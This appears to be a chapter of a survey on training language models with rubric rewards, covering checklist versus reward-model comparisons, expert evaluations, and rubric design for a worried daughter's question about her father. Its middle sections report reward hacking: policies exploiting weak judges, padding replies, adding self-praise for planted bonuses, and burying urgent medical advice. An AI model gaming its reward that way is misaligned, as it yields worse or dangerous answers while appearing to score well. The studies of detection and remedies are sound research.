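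The four replies show why training on a single overall mark might work better than training on summed rubric scores. Suppose the judge reads the rubric, recognises that the medical review matters most, and gives B 9 out of 10, D 7, and both versions of A 3. The mean is 5.5, and the advantages are 1.35 for B, 0.58 for D and −0.96 for each version of A. Training now encourages D's insight and discourages the improved A, although their summed rubric scores were equal. The weights Gunjal and colleagues chose also allow minor criteria to offset a major one, since three optional criteria are together worth 0.9, nearly as much as an essential one.

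The policy trained on overall marks did better on HealthBench than the one trained on summed scores. This result is more convincing because HealthBench computes its own scores by adding up weighted criteria, which should favour the policy trained on summed scores.

But the comparison changed several things at once. The explicit version used separate verdicts and the implicit version used a single call, a choice whose effects vary by judge. The implicit version also let the judge give partial credit, while the explicit one allowed only "met" or "not met". A sum of graded verdicts, or a sum with a rule that fails any answer containing dangerous advice, might have closed the gap. Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice of method to the developer, but say that sums are easier to interpret.

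Weights made little difference in another test, which fits Dawes's work on unweighted sums. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria gave a score of 34.9%, so including more criteria helped more than labelling which ones were essential.

The judge in this experiment could see the rubric when it gave the overall mark, so the mark is closer to Kahneman's structured method than to unaided overall judgement, although nothing forced the judge to score the criteria first. In the HealthBench experiment, training on overall marks given without a rubric produced the weakest of the trained policies, apart from one that learned to imitate expert answers (20.4%).

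### Checklists against two reward models

Gunjal and colleagues didn't use a preference-trained reward model as a baseline. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares checklists directly with two such models.

The researchers took 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. For each one, several small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote weighted yes-or-no questions about the ways a response could fail. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two responses to each instruction. The larger model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every question 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check the answer to a question, such as whether a word appeared, they averaged in the program's result too.

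The researchers trained with direct preference optimisation rather than GRPO. This method requires only a preferred response in each pair, so they chose the one with the higher checklist score. They kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one checklist item. For the baselines, a reward model or an unguided judge chose the preferred response.

The first three of the five tests in the table measure how well a model follows explicit requirements. The last two are win rates against GPT-4 models, based on automated judges' comparisons of whole replies. These rates are corrected for style or length. The IFEval column is the mean of its four published figures.

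| Who chose the better response | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

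Checklist training was the only method that improved the model on all five tests, but the paper's title overstates the result. Checklists did best on the three tests made up of explicit requirements, which are much like checklists. The Skywork reward model did best on both tests of general conversation, and ArmoRM also beat checklists on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues cite this study when they write that checklists "consistently" outperform scalar reward models, but its results on the two conversation tests contradict that claim.

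The comparison between the last two rows is cleaner, because the same model judged the same kind of responses with and without a checklist. Results were better with the checklist in every case. In one example, a user asked for a short greeting to be translated into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a string of nonsense in several languages. When the judge was asked whether the translation was accurate and whether the text was in Spanish, its scores averaged 95.2 for the correct translation and 0 for the nonsense.

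Reward models were nevertheless better at predicting which response people had preferred. On difficult chat examples from the RewardBench test, Skywork picked the preferred response 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklists. On safety examples, the figures were 93.0% and 71.4%. Training with a scorer that predicts preferences better can therefore improve a policy's instruction-following less, perhaps because preferences depend on many things besides whether a response follows instructions.

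Checklists also required a lot of computation. Scoring all the responses took about four days on eight high-end processors. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

### The AI co-scientist and its expert judges

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores to train Qwen3-30B to write research plans, which have no single correct answer, and asked people whether the training had improved the plans. A language model extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, including 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers. A frozen copy of the original model served as the judge. Only the judge could see the rubric, so it could recognise a good plan even if it couldn't have written one.

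The reward was the share of rubric items that the plan satisfied. A satisfied item did not count if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, for example by being vague or needlessly expensive. Early versions of the training had produced very long plans, so a plan over 750 words lost a full point.

Twenty-five experts then compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 machine-learning goals. Three experts examined each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of verdicts. Its plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's plans.

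When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. If each expert had independently preferred the trained model 70% of the time, we would expect about 34 unanimous wins and 3 losses, so the unanimous results are not much stronger evidence than the 70% figure. The experts clearly preferred the trained model on average, but there is little sign that they agreed about which particular plans were better.

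| Question | Experts favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Goel and colleagues say the trained plans were "slightly" less clear and more complex. But the experts favoured the trained model on feasibility only 36.4% of the time, which is more than a slight disadvantage. A rubric taken from a finished paper lists what a plan should include, so it is easier to satisfy by adding steps than by removing them.

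The judge's guidelines included checking for unnecessary cost. During training, the judge rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while a stronger model rated them as less and less efficient. Including feasibility in the criteria didn't help because the judge couldn't assess it.

The researchers also compared the experts with a jury of three leading models. The jury's majority verdicts had a kappa of 0.297 with the experts' consensus, far below any usual threshold. Frequent disagreement among the experts would keep this figure low even if the jury were good. Training also used a different judge, a much weaker model, so 0.297 doesn't measure how reliable the training signal was.

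The 70% preference is consistent with the judge's random errors mostly cancelling out over thousands of verdicts. Its mistake about cost didn't cancel out because it was systematic.

### Comparing each reply with another from the group

In the Open Rubric System (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an automated judge compares two replies, lists the important differences between them, and writes weighted criteria based on those differences. It follows a fixed set of instructions, the "meta-rubric", on what good criteria look like. For each criterion, the judge gives a verdict from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a formula averages the verdicts by weight.

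Suppose the judge compares B with D. Both advise a medical review, so the score on that criterion is 0, with a weight of 5. B is much better on the father's wishes (2, with a weight of 3), and D is slightly clearer about what to do first (−1, with a weight of 2). B's score against D is (0 + 6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

The system picks one reply at random from a group of 16 and compares the other 15 with it, rather than making the 120 comparisons needed to cover every pair. The scores from these comparisons go into the usual advantage formula, along with any results from programs that check fixed requirements such as word counts.

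The method is attractive for the woman's question because a judge that would not otherwise have considered the tablet may identify it when D mentions it and A doesn't. But the criteria change from pair to pair. If the judge compares A with D mainly on warmth and B with D mainly on the father's wishes, the two scores measure different things, but the formula treats them as being on the same scale.

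Jia and colleagues trained the same in-house model three times, changing only the source of the reward. The average over five tests was 68.4 with a preference-trained reward model, 69.4 with rubric scores for single replies, and 71.3 with the pairwise system.

Most of the pairwise system's advantage over the reward model comes from JudgeMark, a test of how well a model judges creative writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The average gain on the other four tests was about one point, and the reward model was one point ahead on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The judge was very large, with 235 billion parameters. If the reward model was smaller, some of the gain may come from using a more capable judge. Scoring replies took 45% of the training time.

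Results were also mixed when the models were the same size. With the small model Qwen3-8B as judge, the pairwise system averaged 82.6% on four tests of choosing the better response, while a reward model trained from Qwen3-8B on 26 million preference pairs averaged 77.6%. However, the reward model scored higher on two of the four tests, including the one that measures agreement with people's preferences (76.4% to 73.5%).

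### Specific criteria and general principles

Before rubric rewards became common, developers argued about whether criteria should be specific or general. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu and colleagues (2023) trained models on the choices of a language model that judged replies by written principles. They compared a list of principles aimed at particular faults, such as a stated desire for power, with a single principle that amounted to doing what is best for humanity. The largest models learned to avoid those faults from the general principle alone, but the detailed list still gave finer control over particular harms.

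In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic also prefers good judgement to strict rules in most situations, because rules can't anticipate everything and may lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. This preference concerns how Claude should behave, so it doesn't imply that a judge should mark Claude's replies without a rubric.

Later studies mostly favour specific criteria, but they also use tests that favour such criteria. In the co-scientist project, a smaller policy satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training and 29.7% after training with both the specific rubrics and the general guidelines. It reached 20.9% when trained without the specific rubrics and 19.8% when trained without the guidelines. The test required plans to satisfy both, so a policy trained on only one was at a disadvantage.

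Viswanathan and colleagues also tried a judge that rated responses on four general qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty. Specific checklists scored higher on InFoBench (84.1 versus 80.0), but the general qualities scored higher on AlpacaEval with the length correction (38.7 versus 37.1).

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a useful later comparison of several kinds of rubric because it used the same training procedure and judge for each. Three other models assessed the results.

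| Reward used in training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One general rubric for the task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| A specific rubric for each request | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Open Rubric System | 56.4 | 58.6 |

The choice between general and specific rubrics made almost no difference. All three methods slightly improved the model's writing but made its role-play worse. Li and colleagues were promoting a different method, which revises the reward during training and scored 57.0 and 65.7, so they had less reason to get the best results from these three. The comparison between general and specific rubrics is fairer, because both were alternatives to their method.

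Specific criteria seem to help most when a good reply must contain particular facts or follow particular instructions. A rubric for a medical question can specify the correct dose instead of just saying "contains correct information". A rubric for a story or a role-played character has fewer such facts to specify.

Popham warned that task-specific criteria give a teacher nothing to teach beyond one task. That seems less of a problem for a policy trained on thousands of different rubrics. The co-scientist model trained only on medical papers showed a 15% relative improvement on machine-learning goals, as judged by a jury of models. None of its rubrics mentioned machine learning, so it must have learned something more general, though that could include a habit of adding steps as well as checking for flaws.

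### When the test is also a rubric

A policy trained on rubrics has an advantage on a test that uses rubrics, even if the criteria differ. Most rubrics reward coverage, so the policy learns to mention more things, which HealthBench also rewards. Reply C, the five stock sentences that earned full marks under the father's original rubric, would do well both in training and on such a test. A higher test score could therefore mean that the policy gives better advice or only that it writes more replies like Reply C.

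The improvement on GPQA-Diamond eases this worry somewhat, because a multiple-choice question has a correct answer and gives no points for coverage. But it was much smaller than the improvement on HealthBench, and choosing the right answer in chemistry is very different from advising a worried daughter. Win rates between whole replies are another partial check, and the Skywork reward model beat the checklists on that measure.

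The co-scientist study has the best evidence that people like what rubric training produces. But it compared the rubric-trained model with the original model, so it can't show that training with a preference-based reward model would have done worse. The studies that did include such reward models relied on automated tests. So none of these experiments establishes that rubric rewards produce better open-ended advice than rewards based on overall preferences. There is much stronger evidence that an automated judge is more effective for training when given a rubric than when given no guidance.

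Researchers could settle the question about reward models by training two copies of the same policy with the same procedure, one on rubric scores and the other on a reward model's scores. Specialists would then choose between replies of similar length from the two copies, without seeing any criteria. This would take a lot of experts' time, since the 300 comparisons in the co-scientist study took 225 hours.

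## What happens when a model is optimised against a rubric

A rubric can rank a batch of replies well and still be a bad target for training. Reply C, the five stock sentences that scored 10 out of 10 on the father's original rubric, does little harm if only one reply in a thousand looks like it. But training changes how common such replies are. If each round of training doubled the odds of the policy writing one, ten rounds would raise their share from 0.1% to about half.

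Researchers call it reward hacking when the training score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including kinds of reply that the rubric's writer never imagined.

### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

The judge can be at fault. Suppose a criterion requires the reply to advise a medical review of the father's new tablet. The policy writes "keep an eye on his health", and the judge marks the criterion as met. A better judge using the same rubric would not award the points.

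The rubric can also be at fault. Another reply does advise the review, then adds eleven paragraphs about bathroom fittings and a false claim about the tablet. The judge applies every criterion correctly, but none covers padding or false claims, so the reply keeps its high score, and a more accurate judge wouldn't change that.

One wrong verdict can affect every reply in a training group. In the earlier group of four, the improved A and D each scored 0.50 and had an advantage of 0. If the judge wrongly credits the improved A with advising the medical review, its score rises to 1.00 and its advantage to +1.24. B's advantage drops from +1.41 to +0.58, and D's drops from 0 to −0.41 although D hasn't changed. Training then discourages D, the reply that told the woman to have the tablet checked before deciding anything.

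In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused this kind of failure. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's rubric scores, but added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for the reply itself. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. Ordinary rubric training raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

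In the instruction-following runs, hacking began around step 116 for the favoured words, step 301 for a favoured format and step 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the words were the most associated with good replies and self-praise the least. The policy probably learned to use the words sooner because training was already reinforcing replies that contained them. A bonus this large is much cruder than a real judge's biases, so the experiment shows how hacking develops but not how often it happens.

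### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for both faults without planting any. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each field they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge.

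A reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same replies with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On the untrained policy's replies, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the training score rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two scores stayed close together.

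Mahmoud and colleagues also measured an "exploitation rate". Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

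By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected nearly two-thirds of the newly credited points. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise.

The rise may overstate how much the policy was still learning to exploit the judge. Once real progress stops, the criteria that still switch from "not met" to "met" will include many borderline ones, on which a weak judge's verdict varies from one reply to the next. HealthBench avoids this problem because it measures the overall level of performance. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of the gain from training. With the strong judge, it ended at 31.6%.

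A language model sorted the 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the reply did not state, and in 29% it accepted something that was only related to what was required. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

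### Better rubric scores, worse replies

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for quality that the rubrics didn't cover. They had the panel compare replies from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

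On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The balance of criteria in the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify nearly 13,000 criteria, and found that 90.2% of the weight went to those that rewarded replies for containing something. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true or the policy to leave something out. During training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Rubric writers can list what a good reply should mention but not every way it could be misleading or long-winded. The imbalance is a plausible but untested explanation, because nobody retrained the policy with the balance corrected.

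"Rubric-free", the paper's term for the second comparison, is also misleading. The judges had no criteria for the particular prompt, but their instructions described five general qualities, including conciseness, and required a reply listing many items with several mistakes to score below a shorter accurate one. So the panel was using a different, more general rubric that penalised much of what training had produced. A reader who wanted thoroughness might have judged the trained policy less harshly, though not for its factual errors.

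Overall quality fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, but even with the strong judge the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

### Making up for a missed vital criterion

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up the criteria is also to blame, because a policy can miss the vital criterion and make up the points on easy ones. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria that were not used in training. The first set was the usual detailed criteria for each conversation, which mostly measure coverage. The second was the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly.

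Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. In another reply, the instruction to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

A rubric can award as many points for a reminder to drink water as for a correct decision about urgency. The reminder is far easier for a small model to produce, so the model learns to give it first.

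The remedy, ProRubric, is the all-or-nothing grouping described earlier. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five groups. It rewrites each group as a paragraph ending with a "failure clause", which cancels the group's points if the reply commits a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares this with other ways of using the same checklist.

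| Reward used in training | Consensus criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original wording, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score, with the checklist in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Cutting the length limit made the replies 42% shorter but hardly helped, so length wasn't the only problem. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, but the original model still did far better on the consensus criteria. The score is still the sum of the groups' points, so extra material still earns points. ProRubric's replies averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model.

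An overall score from a judge that had read the checklist did as well as ProRubric, without any rewriting. A version that gave partial credit for each group also did about as well, at 36.3, so the all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to be the important part. In all these methods, no criterion earns points by itself. The result also fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that overall marks given with the rubric in view made a better training signal than sums.

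Wrong verdicts also contributed to the loss. On nearly half of the consensus criteria after training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed replies that the paper's evaluation judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, failed. Before training, this happened on about a quarter of them.

The damage also depended on the field. In a smaller test of all four fields, a comparable score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The paper does not explain why the writing score rose.

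### Credit for content that is absent

Fan and Yoon (*MetaRubric*, 2026) studied an extreme kind of wrong verdict that they call "vacuous credit", in which the judge accepts a criterion even though nothing in the reply meets it. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge awards the points.

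To test how much judges rely on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 replies that had earned the points for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave the points in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges gave the points in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, then, deleting the required content lowered the rate by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did. These figures depend on GPT-5.5 having deleted everything relevant, since anything it missed could justify some of the awards.

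MetaRubric makes the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest counts. A reply that never mentions the tablet should then get nothing for "advises a medical review of the tablet", even if the judge thinks its general tone is cautious enough.

However, the same judge gives all three scores and could make the same mistake in each. As a separate check, a small language model tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the reply. For example, if a question asks which medicine the doctor should review, the small model can't find the answer in a reply that doesn't name the medicine.

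The full method also revises the rubric during training. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, the benchmark's most difficult subset, compared with 10.6 after ordinary GRPO training. Removing the three-score check lowered the score by 1.2 points. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm without these additions, reached 13.3, and Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once. Their evidence that judges give vacuous credit is much stronger than their evidence that MetaRubric is the best way to prevent its effects.

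### Checking the reference judges against people

The reference scores in all these studies come from language models, which may share the training judge's blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using an F1 score averaged over passes and fails (maximum 100). The panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

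By the experts' standard, the panel was no better than the strong training judge, and the weak judge was only about five points behind. Experts disagree with one another, so 80 may be close to the best possible score. But the replies in this check came from older GPT-4 models and the rubrics were different, so the check can't show whether the panel is right about replies from a model trained to score well with a judge.

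In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 compared with 0.65, on another F1 measure). It did worst on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. This weakness is a concern when training makes replies three or four times as long.

Two judges in the same paper compared replies from the original model and the policy trained on summed criteria, without seeing the rubrics. In medicine, both preferred the original, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%, so they disagreed about whether training had improved the replies.

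Neither study had people compare replies from before and after training. Experts in the co-scientist project did make such a comparison and mostly preferred the trained model's plans, perhaps partly because the project penalised length and gave its judge a list of general faults to look for.

### Four remedies compared

Developers can use a stronger judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, or change the criteria it applies. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubrics before training, and *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubrics as the policy changes.

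| Remedy | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger training judge | HealthBench, end of training | 27.7 | 31.6 |
| Dropping about half the criteria | HealthBench-Hard, late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Dropping about half the criteria | ResearchQA, late in training | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Repairing rubrics beforehand | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 18.2 | 24.3 |
| Revising rubrics during training | Quality of video scripts | 72.0 | 75.8 |

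The gains come from different models and tests, so their sizes can't be used to rank the remedies.

A stronger judge removes many wrong verdicts but does not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. It is also expensive. The one Yang, Guo and colleagues used for reference scores cost twenty times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it only for occasional checks.

A developer who can't afford a stronger judge can stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to choose when to stop without using a judge. The policy writes some replies with the rubric in its prompt, and software calculates how likely the policy would have been to write them without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score gave no indication of when to stop. But the measure only shows whether the policy writes as if it had read the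 rubric, so it misses anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the measure kept improving to the end, although the panel preferred the original model's replies when judging without the rubrics.

Dropping criteria stops the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies the same criterion at every step. All the replies in a group are graded on the same shortened rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. In the science runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and still fell 16.4 points with about half the criteria dropped.

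The method slows the decline by making the reward noisier, especially for a reply whose advantage depends on one criterion. The noise affects good replies as well as tricks. If a step leaves out the medical review criterion, the improved A earns full marks and D earns nothing. On average over many steps, the policy is still trained against the same rubric, with the same omissions and the same easily fooled judge. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, but Yang, Guo and colleagues ran each setting only once.

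Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further, because when one is dropped, the model can still earn points for the same trick from the other. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results when they grouped similar criteria and dropped them together.

Language models can repair a rubric beforehand through a contest like the one suggested earlier for testing Sadler's claims. One model tries to write a bad reply that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the reply has a serious defect, a third rewrites the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. On one set of test questions, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

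Repair improved the rubrics more when the attacking model wrote out a bad reply than when it only described possible defects. On tests of choosing the better of two responses, the rubrics were right 70.1% of the time before repair, 77.1% after repair using written-out replies, and 71.7% after repair using descriptions alone.

In training, the best rival method scored 22.8 on the AlpacaEval test in the table, so the gain over it was about 1.5 points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues offer only indirect evidence on reward hacking. Their policies still did well after corrections for length and formatting. The models can repair only the defects they detect, so if none of them links the falls to the tablet, more rounds will not add that criterion.

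Criteria stop being useful once every reply meets them, so Tian and colleagues revise the rubric during training. When all the replies in a group get full marks on a criterion, a language model replaces it with one aimed at a remaining difference between those replies. Replacements that penalised an observed flaw worked better than those that rewarded a desired quality (75.8 compared with 74.0). This fits the complaint that rubrics include too little about what to avoid.

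Two earlier methods of revising rubrics did worse than the corresponding fixed rubrics when Tian and colleagues adapted them to the same task. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and graded the final scripts, though it graded them on twelve fixed measures. Tian and colleagues report that people judging blind also preferred the new method.

The rule for replacing criteria also has a weakness, because it relies on the judge to decide when every reply has met a criterion. If the judge wrongly accepts "keep an eye on his health" as a medical review in every reply, the criterion about the tablet can be replaced before the policy has ever met it.

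A revised rubric may also suit only the model whose training prompted the revisions. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on MetaRubric's final rubric, it scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 13.0 for the model trained while the rubric was being revised.

### The same problem in preference-trained reward models

Reward hacking predates rubric training. Yang, Guo and colleagues compare their results with 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on learned reward models. In that work too, an independent measure of quality rose at first, then declined as training continued to raise the reward model's score. Research cited in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Any imperfect score can fail in this way if a policy trains on it for long enough.

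Rubrics make some failures easier to trace. Mahmoud and colleagues could list the criteria the judge wrongly marked as met and sort them by cause, which is impossible with a reward model that produces a single number.

On the other hand, a reward model can respond to qualities that nobody listed, so it might penalise padding that a summed rubric ignores. These experiments don't show which kind of reward fails sooner, because the same policy wasn't trained against each.

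## Writing and testing a rubric where no model answer exists

The original rubric for the father gave full marks to Reply C's five stock sentences and left out the tablet, largely because its writer listed topics before reading any replies. Suppose a developer who wants to compare chatbots writes a new rubric, this time after reading the replies. Nagl's review of legal grading draws on German examination law and research on marking to give rules for most of the decisions involved, though Nagl acknowledges that the combination is untested. No one has yet tested an automated grader of legal answers on alternative solutions or on errors that follow from earlier ones.

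### Asking what decided each choice

The developer collects 100 replies from several chatbots and sets 40 aside for testing. A geriatrician, a social worker who arranges care and an adviser to family carers read the other 60, which is enough for them to see all but the rarer faults. These experts then compare pairs of replies that look close in quality, and after each choice they say what decided it.

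If the developer asked the experts what makes a good reply, they would probably list qualities that most replies have, such as clarity and completeness. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise rubrics written by language models for the same fault. Their method has a model look for what separates two particular replies.

Suppose the experts give these reasons, among others:

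| What decided the choice | Resulting criterion |
|---|---|
| One reply explained the falls away and the other noticed the tablet | Advises a prompt review of the tablet because of the falls |
| One told her to ask her father, then planned as if he had agreed | Shows how his answer could change the plan |
| Under one plan, nobody would find him until the evening if he fell | Explains how he would get help if he fell while alone |
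| One was longer and better laid out | None |

The developer also has to keep the experts' own conclusions out of the criteria. Nagl warns that awarding points for a bare result penalises defensible alternatives and rewards guessing. The old criterion "offers an alternative to moving him in" had this fault, because a well-argued case for the move could fail it. A reply can meet the criterion "compares the plan with at least one other arrangement" whether it recommends her spare room, carers in his own home or something else.

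Rubrics have no standard length. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that expert-written rubrics on four benchmarks average between 7.4 and 30.5 criteria. In the data for *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), rubrics average 10.4 criteria for general requests and 18.0 for expert science questions. The writers of those rubrics had to make each criterion objective and limited to one thing, and the full set had to have no overlaps or gaps. Sadler's argument suggests that no writer can rule out every gap, but a writer can still look for them.

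A quick check at this stage is to mix some impostors in with the real criteria and ask experts to rate how relevant each one is. The impostors in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* are criteria from neighbouring subjects, generic statements about quality, and items unrelated to the task. If the experts rate "is well organised" as highly as the criterion on the father's wishes, the real criteria are probably too vague.

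### The complete rubric

After some argument, the experts agree on this version:

| Row | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| | **Every reply** | |
| 1 | Advises a prompt review of the new tablet by a doctor or pharmacist, because of the falls | 0 or 6 |
| 2 | Takes account of what the father wants | 0 if absent; 2 if it tells her to ask him; 4 if it also shows how his answer could change the plan |
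| 3 | Explains how he would get help if he fell while alone | 0 or 2 |
| | **Replies that recommend where he should live** | |
| 4 | Considers what the plan would mean for her job or marriage | 0 or 2 |
| 5 | Compares the plan with at least one other arrangement | 0 or 2 |
| 6 | Suggests a way to test the plan before any step that is hard to undo | 0 or 2 |
| | **Replies that advise waiting for the medical review** | |
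| 7 | Explains how the result could change the decision | 0 or 3 |
| 8 | Explains what to do if the falls continue | 0 or 3 |
| | **Every reply** | |
| 9 | Overall component, with a written reason | 0 to 2 |

The maximum on either route is 20, but two caps apply after the points are added up. A reply that misses row 1 can't score more than 8. A reply that gives her a reason not to seek medical advice about the falls, or tells the father to stop a prescribed medicine on his own, can't score more than 4. The experts set the pass mark at 9 because they would be willing to send her any reply that reaches it.

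Most rows are yes-or-no because, according to Nagl, markers agree better on such verdicts than on finer scales. Nagl adds that this is partly because coarse labels discard information. Row 2 has three levels because the experts kept distinguishing replies that only told her to ask from replies that used the answer. *HEQCO's Guide to Developing Valid and Reliable Rubrics* (McKeown and Lenarcic Biss, 2018) recommends that each row measure one thing at every level, and both of these levels still concern his wishes.

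Setting the ceilings deserves more time than choosing exact weights. In an early version of the coding experiment in Li and colleagues' *CriterAlign*, weights chosen by a language model matched people's votes in 49.6% of cases, and equal weights matched them in 47.5%. By contrast, the first ceiling keeps every reply without a medical review below the pass mark, whatever the weights.

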